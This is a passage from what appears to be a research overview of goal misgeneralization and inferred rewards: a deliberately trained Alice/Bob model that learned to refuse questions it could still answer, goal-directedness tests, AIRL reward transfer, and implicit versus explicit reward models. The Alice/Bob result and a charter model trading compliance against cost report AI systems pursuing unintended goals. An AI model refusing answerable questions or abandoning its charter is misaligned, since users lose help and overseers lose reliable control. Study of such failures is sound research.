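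In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues made the control stricter by using the same questions in both settings. They trained a small language model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the opposite. The model initially chose each character about half the time.

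Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A then raised accuracy on those questions from 0.40 to 0.63 and lowered accuracy on questions labeled B from 0.40 to 0. Since only the labels differed, the model could still answer the B questions but had learned to respond as Alice. Barzdukas and colleagues designed the model to fail this way, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common.

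Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test for whether behavior is goal-directed. It compares how well an agent's path is predicted by assuming that the agent is heading for some square and by assuming that it follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is directly ahead. They tried the test on paths they had constructed in a grid world. For a path to the place where the goal used to be, the probability that the agent was goal-directed was more than 99.9%. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route, it was about 7%. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

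Brown and Young tested for stable goals by having each agent choose between two objects, 100 times for each of the 276 pairs of 24 objects. If an agent has a stable goal, a single score for each object should predict all of its choices. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each of the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, although training had never required the agents to choose between two targets.

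Højmark and colleagues' comparison also rules out a general loss of competence, because the two copies' training differed only in which preferences the documents attributed to the grader and the leadership.

The objection is stronger for some other agents. Several of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents navigated well but showed no preference between the gem and the red line. Baines and colleagues' charter model whose training data included 2% conflicting examples followed the charter less often as doing so became more expensive. Price made little difference when the training data had no such examples. A program that weighs the charter against its cost would describe the model trained with conflicting examples better than one that only follows the charter or only maximizes profit.

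### Reusing a reward in another maze or body

The same kind of test works for a reward inferred from behavior. An experimenter can change the environment, train a new agent on the inferred reward and see whether the new agent does what the original agent would have wanted.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a method that trains two networks against each other. One network, the discriminator, learns to tell an expert's actions from a learner's, and the learner tries to fool it. The discriminator gives action a in state s a score f(s, a) and estimates the probability that it came from the expert as

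exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes that action. Once the learner matches the expert, the best estimate is one half, so exp f must equal π. The score is then the logarithm of the expert's action probability.

This score favors copying the expert, like the inferred rewards that Cao and colleagues warn about. If someone moves a wall in a maze, the score still favors the old route, even if the wall now blocks it.

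Fu and colleagues' method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), splits the score into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms with h are potential shaping, so they can absorb what the expert knew about which states lead to the goal. The reward g depends only on the state, so it gives every action in a state the same score and can't record which one the expert preferred. A new agent trained on g alone has to find its own route under the new dynamics.

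Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are suitably connected. The ring of four cells does not meet the connection condition because the agent alternates between even and odd cells. Fu and colleagues also state that only rewards that depend on the state alone carry over to all dynamics, but potential shaping that uses the state the agent actually reaches is a counterexample.

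In a simulated maze, the expert had to go around one side of a wall, but in the test the opening was on the other side. Only agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Rewards that depended on both state and action led agents back to the blocked path.

In a second test, Fu and colleagues changed the agent's body. The expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, and they then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The table gives average scores over five runs.

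| What guides the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on an older method's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| New policy trained on an older method's state-and-action reward | −44.8 |
| Policy copied from the healthy ant | −58.8 |

The copied policy was nearly optimal in the healthy ant, so it produced much the same behavior there as the true reward. The score of 315.5 shows that the disabled ant could still move forwards, so its injuries alone don't explain the other failures. Making the reward depend only on the state was not enough by itself. The older method performed poorly even on the healthy ant, and its state-only reward did no better on the disabled ant than its other reward.

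Restricting the reward to states can also exclude part of the true goal. On a simulated cheetah whose body didn't change, agents trained with AIRL's unrestricted reward scored 1,839.8, while those trained with its state-only version scored 891.9. The cheetah's true reward probably depends partly on its actions, which a state-only reward can't express.

Later work repeated the ant test with mixed results. *f-IRL* (2020) reports that a disabled ant crawled forwards using a reward learned by a different method. When its researchers ran AIRL, they could not match the performance that Fu and colleagues had reported. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds more complicated mazes and an ant with legs twice as long, and finds that transfer depends on which learning algorithm AIRL uses. When an inferred reward fails in a new body, it may therefore have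 the wrong form, or the training that produced it may have gone badly.

### Reading a reward off a language model

A language model's probabilities also define a reward, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Rafailov and colleagues use this form to represent each class of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt. A model trained on human preferences can therefore serve as an *implicit* reward model. An *explicit* reward model uses the same network but adds a small output layer that turns its internal representation of a response into a score.

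In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model on the same data. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the training rewarded four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. The researchers then tested the reward models on paraphrases. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind ranked correctly on new prompts, averaged over four language models.

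| Responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased | 1.00 | 0.019 |

The two kinds agree on every comparison with the original wording, so they pass a version of the equal-outputs test that compares rankings on the data. But they rank paraphrased responses differently, so they are different functions and can't belong to the same class. The implicit model ranked nearly all the paraphrased pairs backwards, whereas a model that had merely lost its ability to judge would get about half of them right by guessing.

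A simple case shows why implicit models have trouble with new words. Suppose an implicit model learns to prefer "yes" to "no" while its internal representations stay fixed. Each update changes only the output weights for those two words. The probabilities of "sure" and "nope" still change, because all the probabilities must sum to 1, but they change by the same factor. Their implicit rewards therefore stay equal, so the model never learns to rank one above the other. An explicit model can rank them correctly if its network already represents "sure" as similar to "yes".

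With longer responses, the implicit model can perform worse than random guessing. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of words that could replace it, and a paraphrase is likely to contain those words. Training can therefore lower the reward of a response that means the same as a preferred one.

The difference also appeared with realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six language models on general chat preferences, then paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French and Spanish. Explicit models were usually more accurate on the altered responses. When the subject changed to mathematics or programming, implicit models did as well or better, so an explicit model isn't the safer choice for every kind of change.

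Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is generally much harder than checking one. The implicit model could not produce any correct routes itself, but it picked out the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model.
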